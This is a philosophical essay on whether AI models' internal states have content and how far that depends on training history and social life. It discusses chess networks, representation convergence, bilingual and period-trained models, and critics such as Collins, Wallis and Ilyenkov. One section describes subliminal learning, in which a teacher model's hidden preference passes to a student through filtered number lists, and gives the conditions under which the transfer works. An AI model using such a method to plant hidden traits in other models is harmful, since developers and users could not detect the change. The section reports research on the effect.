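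McGrath and colleagues could not predict every concept this way, and did especially badly with some pawn concepts. They also warn that a network may contain something that only correlates with a human concept. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give reason to take this warning seriously. In another network, which plays at grandmaster level, they could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers contribute most to the network's strength, so much of its skill may depend on distinctions that people have no words for.

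### What four grandmasters learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of these distinctions in AlphaZero and teach them to people. They searched its internal activity for patterns associated with choosing one plan over another. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were rare in human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and tried new ones. The share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's move rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

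Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to an unfamiliar type of puzzle. But the grandmasters probably learned something about chess that AlphaZero had found without people. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a conversational version of AlphaZero could teach such ideas better by working out each player's zone of proximal development and setting puzzles within it.

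The grandmasters' progress doesn't show that AlphaZero was thinking about anything, just as learning about past droughts from tree rings doesn't show that trees think about droughts. Theories like Dretske's offer a better argument that it was. Suppose a pattern of activity in the network tends to appear when the king is in danger, and training strengthened the pattern's influence because moves that took account of the danger won more games. The pattern can also appear by mistake, when an attack only looks dangerous. On Dretske's theory, this is enough for the pattern to represent danger to the king, so AlphaZero would have content as well as skill. Hutto and Myin would presumably credit it only with skill, since it never says anything that others could challenge. More chess experiments are unlikely to settle this disagreement.

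If Dretske is right, AlphaZero is also a counterexample to the necessity claim, at least if that means a thinker must have learned from others to have thoughts about chess positions. Such thoughts could still depend on a social practice. People invented chess, and programmers wrote its rules into AlphaZero's training, so an antireductionist can say that AlphaZero castles only because there is a human game in which that move counts as castling.

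### Playing both sides of the board

When AlphaZero trained, a single network, with the same weights, chose the moves for both sides. One could still call this a social history, because AlphaZero played millions of games against an opponent that exploited its mistakes, but it is more like a girl playing chess alone and turning the board round after every move. She can learn a lot that way, but nobody with a different point of view ever corrects her. Davidson would not accept AlphaZero's training as triangulation, because there is no second creature.

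AlphaZero's openings also developed very differently from those of people, who do learn from one another. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits, from zero if everyone makes the same move to 4.32 if all twenty possible moves are equally common. In human games recorded between 1400 and 1800, the variety was 0.33, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 among top players. AlphaZero's variety instead fell from 4.32 at the start of training to around 3 after a million steps. Early human players may have stuck to one move partly because they copied it from each other, though the database has only 135 games from those four centuries.

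McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. The table shows how likely each network was to choose each of two replies to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

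Two training runs settled firmly on the knight move and two on the other reply. Grandmasters long thought the knight move slightly worse, but they now consider the two replies about equally good, so neither pair of networks made a mistake.

The four networks did not really have the same history, because each learned from its own games. Small differences between the networks at the start would have led to different games and so to different lessons. The comparison therefore does not show that the same history can have different results. The same difficulty arises in comparing children whose parents adjust their lessons to each child.

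### Human text first, then rewards

Current reasoning models first learn from human text, and their training resembles AlphaZero's only later, when developers reward them for correct answers. The OpenAI model behind the mathematical result of May 2026 was a general-purpose one, but we can't tell from that how much of its success came from the text and how much from the rewards.

The result is therefore weaker evidence about learning without other people than AlphaZero's chess, though it is a more impressive achievement. A model can find a proof that no person had thought of and still have learned the ideas of a proof, a set and a prime number from mathematicians' writing. Testing whether it could have learned these ideas another way would require training a model on mathematical problems without any human mathematics, and it isn't obvious how to state the problems to such a model.

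### Similar neighbours in different networks

Existing text is more useful than self-play for testing full determination, because it stays the same whichever network learns from it. Researchers can then ask whether different networks come to represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks get larger, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. Their explanation is that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

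If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis were true, networks would represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they became more capable, and their design and particular training history would matter less and less. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for this is an artifact of how researchers measure similarity. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of two networks' representations, and these give wider networks higher scores even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers from two networks and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

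Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling. They paired one network's representation of each item with the other network's representation of an unrelated item, as if comparing "cup" with "bridge", and counted only similarity above the level found in these mismatched pairs. Most of the overall convergence then disappeared, but the networks still tended to agree on which items are close to each other. If the nearest neighbours of "cup" in one network are "mug" and "glass", they tend to be the same in another, although the distances between them may differ. This agreement is unlikely to be luck, because two unrelated networks should share only about 1% of the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a set of 1,001.

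*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and finds that they are most alike in how they process their input and less alike when they reason about it. On one measure of overall similarity, where 1 is the maximum, the trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Training seems to have made the networks less similar. The shuffling results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers, but a high score need not come from shared learning.

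A network's design may matter more than who trained it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that process text only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder also uses later words. The three left-to-right models were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5, and this difference in design predicted similarity better than the organisation or the data source did, but a measure based on nearest neighbours did not separate the two groups.

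Defenders of full determination can accept all these differences, because their claim is about content, not how a network encodes it. But the similarities don't help them much. The representations of a cup, a mug and a glass might have the same neighbours in two networks trained in different towns, even if only one town counts a tumbler as a cup. Similar neighbours show that the two networks relate their representations to one another in a similar way, but not that the representations are about the same things.

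### A love of wolves in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and reports repeat experiments with other models. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest without telling it about cats. When asked for their favourite animal, some students say "cat" much more often than before the training.

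Cloud and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's preference for cats chiefly when the two had the same starting point. So two students with different starting points could learn from the same lists of numbers, and only one might come to favour cats. A rough explanation is that an instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. If the student began as a copy of the teacher, the easiest way to produce those numbers may be to change in the same direction, which can also make it more likely to say "cat". In a network with a different starting point, those numbers may have no such connection to cats.

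Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. In their main experiments they trained copies of a model called Qwen on 10,000 answers at a time, using a method called LoRA. This leaves a table of the model's weights, *W*₀, unchanged and adds a small correction made from two narrow tables, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The rank, *r*, limits how complicated the correction can be, and *α* sets its strength. The preference passed most strongly at intermediate ranks. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights instead.

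The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a user's question. Before any training on numbers, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. One group of students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with a system prompt that called them ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, they mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers, compared with only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The name in the prompt made so much difference that it would be odd to say these students simply had a new thought about wolves.

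Subliminal learning is good evidence that the effect of a lesson depends on the learner, but it is a weaker objection to full determination than it seems. The shared starting point was usually a model already trained on a huge amount of text, so students with different starting points had different histories before they were trained on any numbers. A defender of full determination could say that only learners with the same whole history should end up with the same content.

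The experiment also raises the question of how to describe a history. Nobody would learn anything about wolves from reading the numbers, so a description of what the student's lessons meant would miss whatever passed from teacher to student. Burge's patient presents the opposite problem, because a list of the sounds he heard leaves out what his neighbours meant by "arthritis".

### Wedding dresses in eight more languages

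Adding a second language to a model's training can change how it represents words in the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 small models of the same design. Some learned only English, and the others learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Brides traditionally wear red in much of China, so a model that also learned Chinese might represent "wedding dress" as closer to "red" and further from "white" than an English-only model would.

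The numbers inside two networks cannot be compared directly, because each network arranges its representations in its own way. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used 3,000 common English words to line up each pair of models, as one might turn a map until its towns lie over those on another. They then took 1,000 different English concepts and measured where each one fell between 50 pairs of opposites, such as red and white or sacred and secular.

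Two English-only models with different random starting weights also disagree a little about these positions, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the normal amount of disagreement:

extra disagreement = (English-only compared with bilingual) − (English-only compared with English-only)

A result of zero would mean that the second language made no more difference than a new random start. The table shows the median for the eight languages. Mukherjee and colleagues matched the models either by the amount of English in their training data or by length of training, and used either the same English documents or different ones.

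| Matched for | English documents | Median extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was above zero in all 32 comparisons, although some of the estimates for single languages were uncertain. It was largest in the middle layers, where a network has already combined a word with its context. Different languages could move the same concept in opposite directions. These results are good reasons to accept the causal claim for the models' internal representations. But the models had only 310 million parameters, each bilingual condition was trained from a single random start, and nobody tested whether the models would have written anything different.

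The models may not have differed in content either. A woman in Shanghai and a woman in Leeds can both think about wedding dresses, though one imagines red silk and the other white lace. They have different expectations about the same kind of thing, as Burge's patient and his doctor have different beliefs about arthritis. The bilingual models might likewise share a concept with the English-only models but associate different things with it. An internalist who thinks a concept consists in its associations would say the content did differ, but could explain the difference by what is inside the models, without making their history part of the content.

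### Models that know nothing after 1913

Researchers have also trained models on text from a single period. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of historical text and filtered out anything written later. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they used only words that appear in the old documents. Their test about 2,344 events checks both such a model's knowledge and whether later information has leaked in. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does something similar for Polish, with 3.1 billion words from before 1918. It points out that a modern model responding as if it lived in the past has to avoid using what it learned about later events, a problem that a model trained only on old text doesn't have.

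Training a model only on text from the relevant period does not make it better at every task involving that period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answers. When the models had to write answers, commercial models trained on modern text did much better. The commercial models were presumably trained on far more text, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the period the text came from.

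A model trained only on text written up to 1913 cannot have read about penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. This is a simple causal dependence, and it doesn't show that the model could never form the idea, since Fleming formed it without reading about it. A more interesting case is a word whose meaning has changed, such as "computer", which in 1913 usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. Both the 1913 model and a modern one might write "The computer made a mistake". If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that models can inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text, the 1913 model's sentence is about a person and the modern one's is probably about a machine. But the two models also differ internally, and an internalist can say that this explains why their sentences are about different things.

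## Where the comparison between AI systems and human minds fails

Critics of the comparison often start with how models and children learn from other people. A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier learns from people who were not writing to it and who have nearly all died, while a girl learning to count may have a father who watches her finger as she counts. Critics add that children share needs and activities with adults before they can talk, that other people hold speakers to what they say, and that nobody can copy or edit a child. Some of these are differences of degree, which developers could narrow by giving models more of something they already have, but a difference of kind would remain however far developers went.

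### Brought up on the internet

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, argues that people get most of their knowledge from the groups they belong to, beginning with a family. A family is a good place to start because it is small and consistent. Parents call a rattle a "rattle" every time, and in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins speculates that this is how babies learn that the world is stable and that some statements are true. If the parents sometimes called the rattle "dog" or "mother", the baby might never learn to name anything.

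A language model is trained on everything at once, including lies, without first being brought up in a family. Developers then use human feedback to correct its behaviour, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He thinks the problem is the missing upbringing, not a lack of consciousness. To show this, he imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet, but nobody to bring her up or guide her reading. She would be conscious, but he thinks she would form no stable view of the world.

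Collins's example is useful because it removes social life and leaves the rest of the human being in place. But the internet is more reliable about some things than others. Nearly everyone who writes about rattles calls them rattles. People online disagree about vaccines, but so do families. When Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every model answered no. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), they suggest that the answer may have come from agreement in the training text or from developers overriding that text.

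Many people also learn from exchanges they took no part in, as a historian of Rome does without ever having spoken to a Roman. But she learned to talk before she learned to read, so her case shows only that reading can extend a mind that other people helped to form. No human has been in the position of Collins's newborn. Language models come closest, and they have learned to use words very well. They also get some practice in conversation, since people rank their answers in post-training, and users later ask them questions and complain about the answers.

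Collins and Thorne have a better argument, about knowledge that nobody has written down. When one type of laser was new, many scientists built it from circuit diagrams and put a heavy capacitor on the bench. The laser didn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser were likely to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept a wire short, which was essential, but they could succeed without knowing why. A model trained on every diagram would have missed the need for a short wire.

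Experts also learn from one another what to ignore. Collins once sent some gravitational wave physicists a well-written paper in which a physics professor rejected their methods. They decided not to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because it looked like a typical attack on relativity. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists acquire this judgement mostly by talking in small groups that models cannot join.

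These examples show that a model may lack some of what experts know, not that it lacks content altogether. The builders who put the capacitor on the bench were still thinking about lasers. Collins also doesn't claim that the gap must be permanent. He suggests that a computer that could understand speech and recognise objects might be brought up in a family, and he and Thorne imagine a model learning physics by listening to physicists. So the difference between records and participation is one of degree, though it is currently large.

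### A car or a goat

Collins and Thorne tested models with a variation on a well-known puzzle. A game show host has put a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and reveals a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, because that raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds.

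In April 2025 Collins and Thorne added to the Monty Hall problem that the players had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked still advised switching. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that the contestant might now prefer a goat, and one pointed out that goats give milk. Collins and Thorne concluded that models do well when people have already discussed a problem in writing, and badly when they haven't.

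The comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle to the people first, so the apocalypse would have stood out as new. They also left out four of the 14 human replies, including two that gave a short answer without reasons. A person who wrote only "yes" may have ignored the apocalypse, as the models did. Even so, 20 out of 20 is a striking result for the models of that time.

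Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, because people will have written about it by then. This may be right, but it means later success on the same puzzle could not count against their theory. A better test would give current models and people the same preparation and then a new puzzle.

Collins and Thorne's claim that models match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought is out of date. In May 2026, OpenAI's model solved a mathematical problem for which nobody had written down a solution. Collins and Thorne accept that computers can contribute to research in fields with settled rules, and mathematics may be such a field. The proof therefore does less to weaken their point about judging which strange papers deserve attention.

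### Ducks, slabs and knights

Two people can carry a sofa without speaking, each stopping when the other does. Peter Wallis, who studies how people communicate with machines, thinks children take part in activities like this before they use words to refer to anything. *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) describes a toddler, Amara, who wakes up and says "duck". She may only be repeating a sound that went with an exciting morning at the pond, or she may have said "yuk" about her nappy. But her grandfather hears a request and takes her to see the ducks. She learns that the sound leads to the pond, and later that it refers to the birds.

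Wallis thinks language models are still at Amara's stage. They have learned practices, which are familiar patterns of activity such as playing chess or convincing somebody, and they complete whichever practice has begun. On this view, a model that recommended putting glue on pizza was carrying on the practice of convincing, not really thinking about glue. Wallis argues that children learn to use words as symbols for things by interacting with adults in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, and that models still need somebody to teach them.

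In a second paper, *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026), Wallis develops an example from Wittgenstein. A bricklayer calls "slab!" or "block!", and a child fetches the right piece. After helping with enough towers, the child picks up a pyramid as soon as the bricklayer has used three blocks. The bricklayer may assume the child is thinking of the finished tower, but the child may only remember what usually comes next.

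This is a plausible description of a beginner, but it fits language models less well. Wallis's evidence includes chess games played by a version of GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2026. He argues that it was completing a series of moves and need not have been thinking about pieces. He gives the example "Nf3 Nc6", where N stands for knight, and says that both moves refer to the same knight at different times. The first is White's knight and the second is Black's. This mistake is easy to make, but a player who kept making it would soon try an illegal move. Most games eventually reach a position that nobody has recorded, so it is hard to complete a good one without keeping track of the pieces.

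Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, yet it kept track of its board. So a system that learns to complete a practice can come to track the things involved in it without being taught to. Wallis might reply that a board game is much simpler than the world of ducks and pizza. But he admits that what models can do is "a moving target". One of his examples of a missing mental tool is that models once could not add very large numbers, which is hardly true of models that solve open problems in mathematics.

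Wallis's argument about shared life is stronger. Amara wants something, and if her grandfather takes her to the wrong place, she will let him know. As far as anyone can tell, a model doesn't mind if a user misunderstands it. *Artificial Intelligence Inheriting the Historical Crisis in Psychology* (El Maouch and Jin, 2022), which also draws on Vygotsky, includes needs and desires among the requirements for a mind.

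Having needs is not enough for thought. Wallis simulated a robot vacuum cleaner that remembers a route which once ended in "eating" and follows it again when eating becomes the priority. The robot has something like hunger, but Wallis doesn't credit it with thoughts about food. It is harder to say whether thought requires needs. The rat under the shed learned because it was hungry, but a score can replace food as the reward when training a model that needs nothing. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, such training may be enough to give the model's internal states content.

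The difference in shared activity between AI systems and humans is one of degree, since robots that worked beside people could narrow it. Having no needs at all might be a difference of kind. But it is not obvious that content depends on having needs, since a person too depressed to want anything can still notice that it is raining.

### Holding a model to its word

If a girl says there are seven cups, her father can show her the eighth, and she can answer that it is really a jug. The workers who rank a model's answers in post-training also correct it in a way, but they need not give a reason for their choice, and the model has no chance to object.

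Correction during use is closer to the human case. Suppose a model tells Jonas that a museum opens on Mondays, and he finds the door locked. If he complains in the same conversation, the model can withdraw its claim and suggest Tuesday. In Brandom's terms, Jonas has treated the model as committed to what it said, and it has responded appropriately. Mira responded in much the same way when Jonas found the eighth cup.

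A user who starts a new conversation has a problem if the model has no record of the earlier one. In 2024 Collins observed that ChatGPT forgot each exchange once it ended. By 2026 he and Thorne allowed that models might store what individual users tell them. Such memory is often a set of notes that the model reads before it answers. But people use diaries and receipts to remember what they have promised, so it would be odd to disqualify a model for using notes.

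Collins and his colleagues also think models are too ready to make claims. In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), Collins, Thorne and two co-authors sort models' failures into 13 kinds and trace them mainly to where models get their information. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they argue that people develop a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, which includes knowing when to admit uncertainty. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis.

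Better training could reduce this fault. Developers can score a confident mistake lower than an honest "I don't know", as a good teacher would. It may be harder to give a model something to lose. If Mira keeps miscounting, her friends stop relying on her, and she probably cares about that, whereas when a model keeps making mistakes, its developer loses customers. Brandom's account doesn't obviously require speakers to care about their reputation, so by his standard this difference is one of degree. But it is always clear that Mira made her claim, and it may not be clear who made a model's.

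### Two copies and two uncles

A developer can save a model's weights and run many copies at once. Suppose one user tells a copy that her uncle has a boat, and another user tells a second copy about his neighbour's bakery. The weights stay the same, but the copies are processing different text, so their internal activity differs. An internalist and an externalist can agree that the copies have different information.

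Text given to a language model can greatly change which claims it endorses. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a few fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. It then endorsed claims that the ordinary version, with the same weights, rejected.

Now suppose that the man in Lima also has an uncle Oskar and types the same words as the woman. If the developer removes the randomness in how the copies choose words, the copies can go through the same internal states and produce the same replies. They are then, for all practical purposes, intrinsic duplicates with different social interaction histories. A developer could make such a pair of models in a few minutes, whereas philosophers have to imagine such a pair of people. Both copies produce the sentence "Oskar has a boat", which is true of the uncle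 in Leeds but false of the uncle in Lima, who sold his last week.

Resetting and editing produce two more pairs. In the second pair, one copy has talked with the woman every day for a year and kept notes. The developer deletes the notes, which leaves it exactly like a copy that nobody has spoken to. In the third pair, people's corrections train one copy to say that a museum closes on Mondays, while an engineer works out the same change and makes it directly to the other copy's weights. The table compares accounts that base content on the community (Burge and Kripke), on learned functions (Dretske and Millikan), and on internal states alone.

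| Pair | Community | Learned function | Internalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words about two uncles | "Oskar" refers to different men | Same function, applied to different men | Same content, applied to different men |
| Reset copy and new copy | Same content | Same content | Same content |
| Trained copy and edited copy | Same, if both use words from the same community | Same, if the edit only recombines existing states | Same content |

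These answers assume that models can have content at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that neither copy refers to anyone, because neither intends to use the name as its user did.

All three accounts allow one copy's sentence to be true and the other's false. An internalist can treat "Oskar" like the word "this", whose reference depends on the present situation, but a small change to the story shows that the past matters too. The woman goes to make tea, and the man from Lima sits down at her computer and asks whether Oskar has a boat. The copy says yes. The man may think the answer is about his own uncle, but it seems to be about hers, because the copy got the name from her. If models refer at all, this is a good case of a past exchange fixing what a word refers to.

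The reset copy had a year of conversation that the new copy never had, yet none of the three accounts gives a reason to think the two now differ in content. A past exchange can help fix the content of a present state only if the two are connected in some way. The same is presumably true of people. If somebody told the girl about Oskar while she was asleep and it left no trace, she would not be thinking about him the next day.

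Editing is harder for the learned-function account to explain, because no training selected the new connection for its effects. If the engineer has only joined the model's existing states for the museum and for Monday, these can keep the functions they acquired in training, and the result can be true or false, just as a person can use old concepts to form a new belief. But suppose the engineer adds a new pattern of activity that responds to descriptions of a newly discovered beetle. On a strict version of the account, the pattern represents nothing until learning has kept it because it was useful. On a looser version, the engineer's purpose gives the pattern a function, as a designer's purpose does for a fuel gauge. If a faulty disk happened to make the same change, there would be no such purpose, so the pattern would lack content even on the looser version.

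A deliberate copy of a model has the weights it has because of what the original learned, so different training would have produced a different copy. Swampman, the duplicate of Davidson created by lightning, matches him only by luck, and the lightning could still have produced the same Swampman if Davidson had lived in a different house. A theorist who ties content to learned functions can therefore say that the copied model inherits its functions from the original. Anyone who requires each copy to do its own learning would have to deny content to nearly every model in use, because users normally talk to copies.

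People cannot be copied in practice, but if someone deliberately made an exact copy of the girl, the same reasoning would apply to her, so copying doesn't show that models and people get content in different ways. Copying matters more for commitments. If one copy promises to remind the woman of Oskar's birthday, it isn't obvious whether the promise binds the other copies. The best human comparison may be a shop, which a customer can hold to what one assistant said yesterday even if someone else is at the counter today, but a shop is an organisation and Mira is a person. Since people normally have one body and one continuous life, models and people seem to differ in kind in who the speaker is.

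### The thinking ear

Ilyenkov believed that the right internal processes alone could not make a machine think. In the 1960s many Soviet scientists hoped that cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, would explain thought. He answered them partly with a satirical story in 1968. *The philosophical disability of reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) retells the story, in which an inventor builds machines that keep improving themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear every sound on Earth. Space is silent, so the ear has nothing left to hear, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines set up a Black Box to make such contradictions disappear. Eventually they cut off the inventor's head for excessive thinking and replace it with a memory device.

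Chukhrov takes the story to show that a machine has to solve a contradiction or get rid of it, whereas human thought develops by working through contradictions. This may be a fair criticism of programs that follow fixed rules. It is less convincing about reasoning models, which often write down two incompatible ideas and go on comparing them, though they may not do this well.

Ilyenkov held that people think with the help of their brains, not that brains think, so a computer that imitated a brain would imitate only one organ of thought. This is his main argument, and it doesn't depend on how a machine handles contradictions. According to Chukhrov, he concluded that anyone who wanted to build artificial thought would have to create a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one.

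There is no obvious reason why the machines' civilisation would have to be independent. The girl did not need a new civilisation to think, because she could join her father's. Ilyenkov liked to tell a story about Suvorov, a deafblind student from Zagorsk who was asked how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing. Suvorov answered that he saw and heard through his friends and all humankind. If a person can see through other people's eyes in this sense, a machine that had never seen a cup might be able to as well.

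Ilyenkov could reply that Suvorov had also eaten, dressed and worked with other people, whereas a machine built to serve people is only a tool in human activity, as an abacus is when it helps a class to count. This is a reasonable objection to treating every useful machine as a thinker. But a model that finds a proof nobody knew is much less like an abacus, and a robot that shared people's work for years would be even less like one. Ilyenkov's argument is therefore stronger against a machine with no part in social life than against every possible machine.

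Ilyenkov also argued, in Chukhrov's account, that nobody could program a human mind into a computer, because a person's reason never has a fixed form that could serve as input. This does mark a difference between people and models, since developers can save a model at any moment. The argument is an objection to transferring a human mind to a machine, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns to think for itself. Ilyenkov could add that saving a model's weights leaves out the people it talks with and the practices its words belong to. A community externalist would say the same about copying a brain.

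Chukhrov also argues, following the philosopher Boris Groys, that human reason depends on the risk and awareness of death. This objection would apply even to a machine with a full history of social interaction. Developers can restore a deleted model from a saved copy, so it doesn't face death as people do, and neither would any other machine with a backup. This could well affect what a machine cared about or how it planned. But a thought can have content without the thinker being aware of death, since a two-year-old who knows nothing about death can still think that her grandmother is in the garden.
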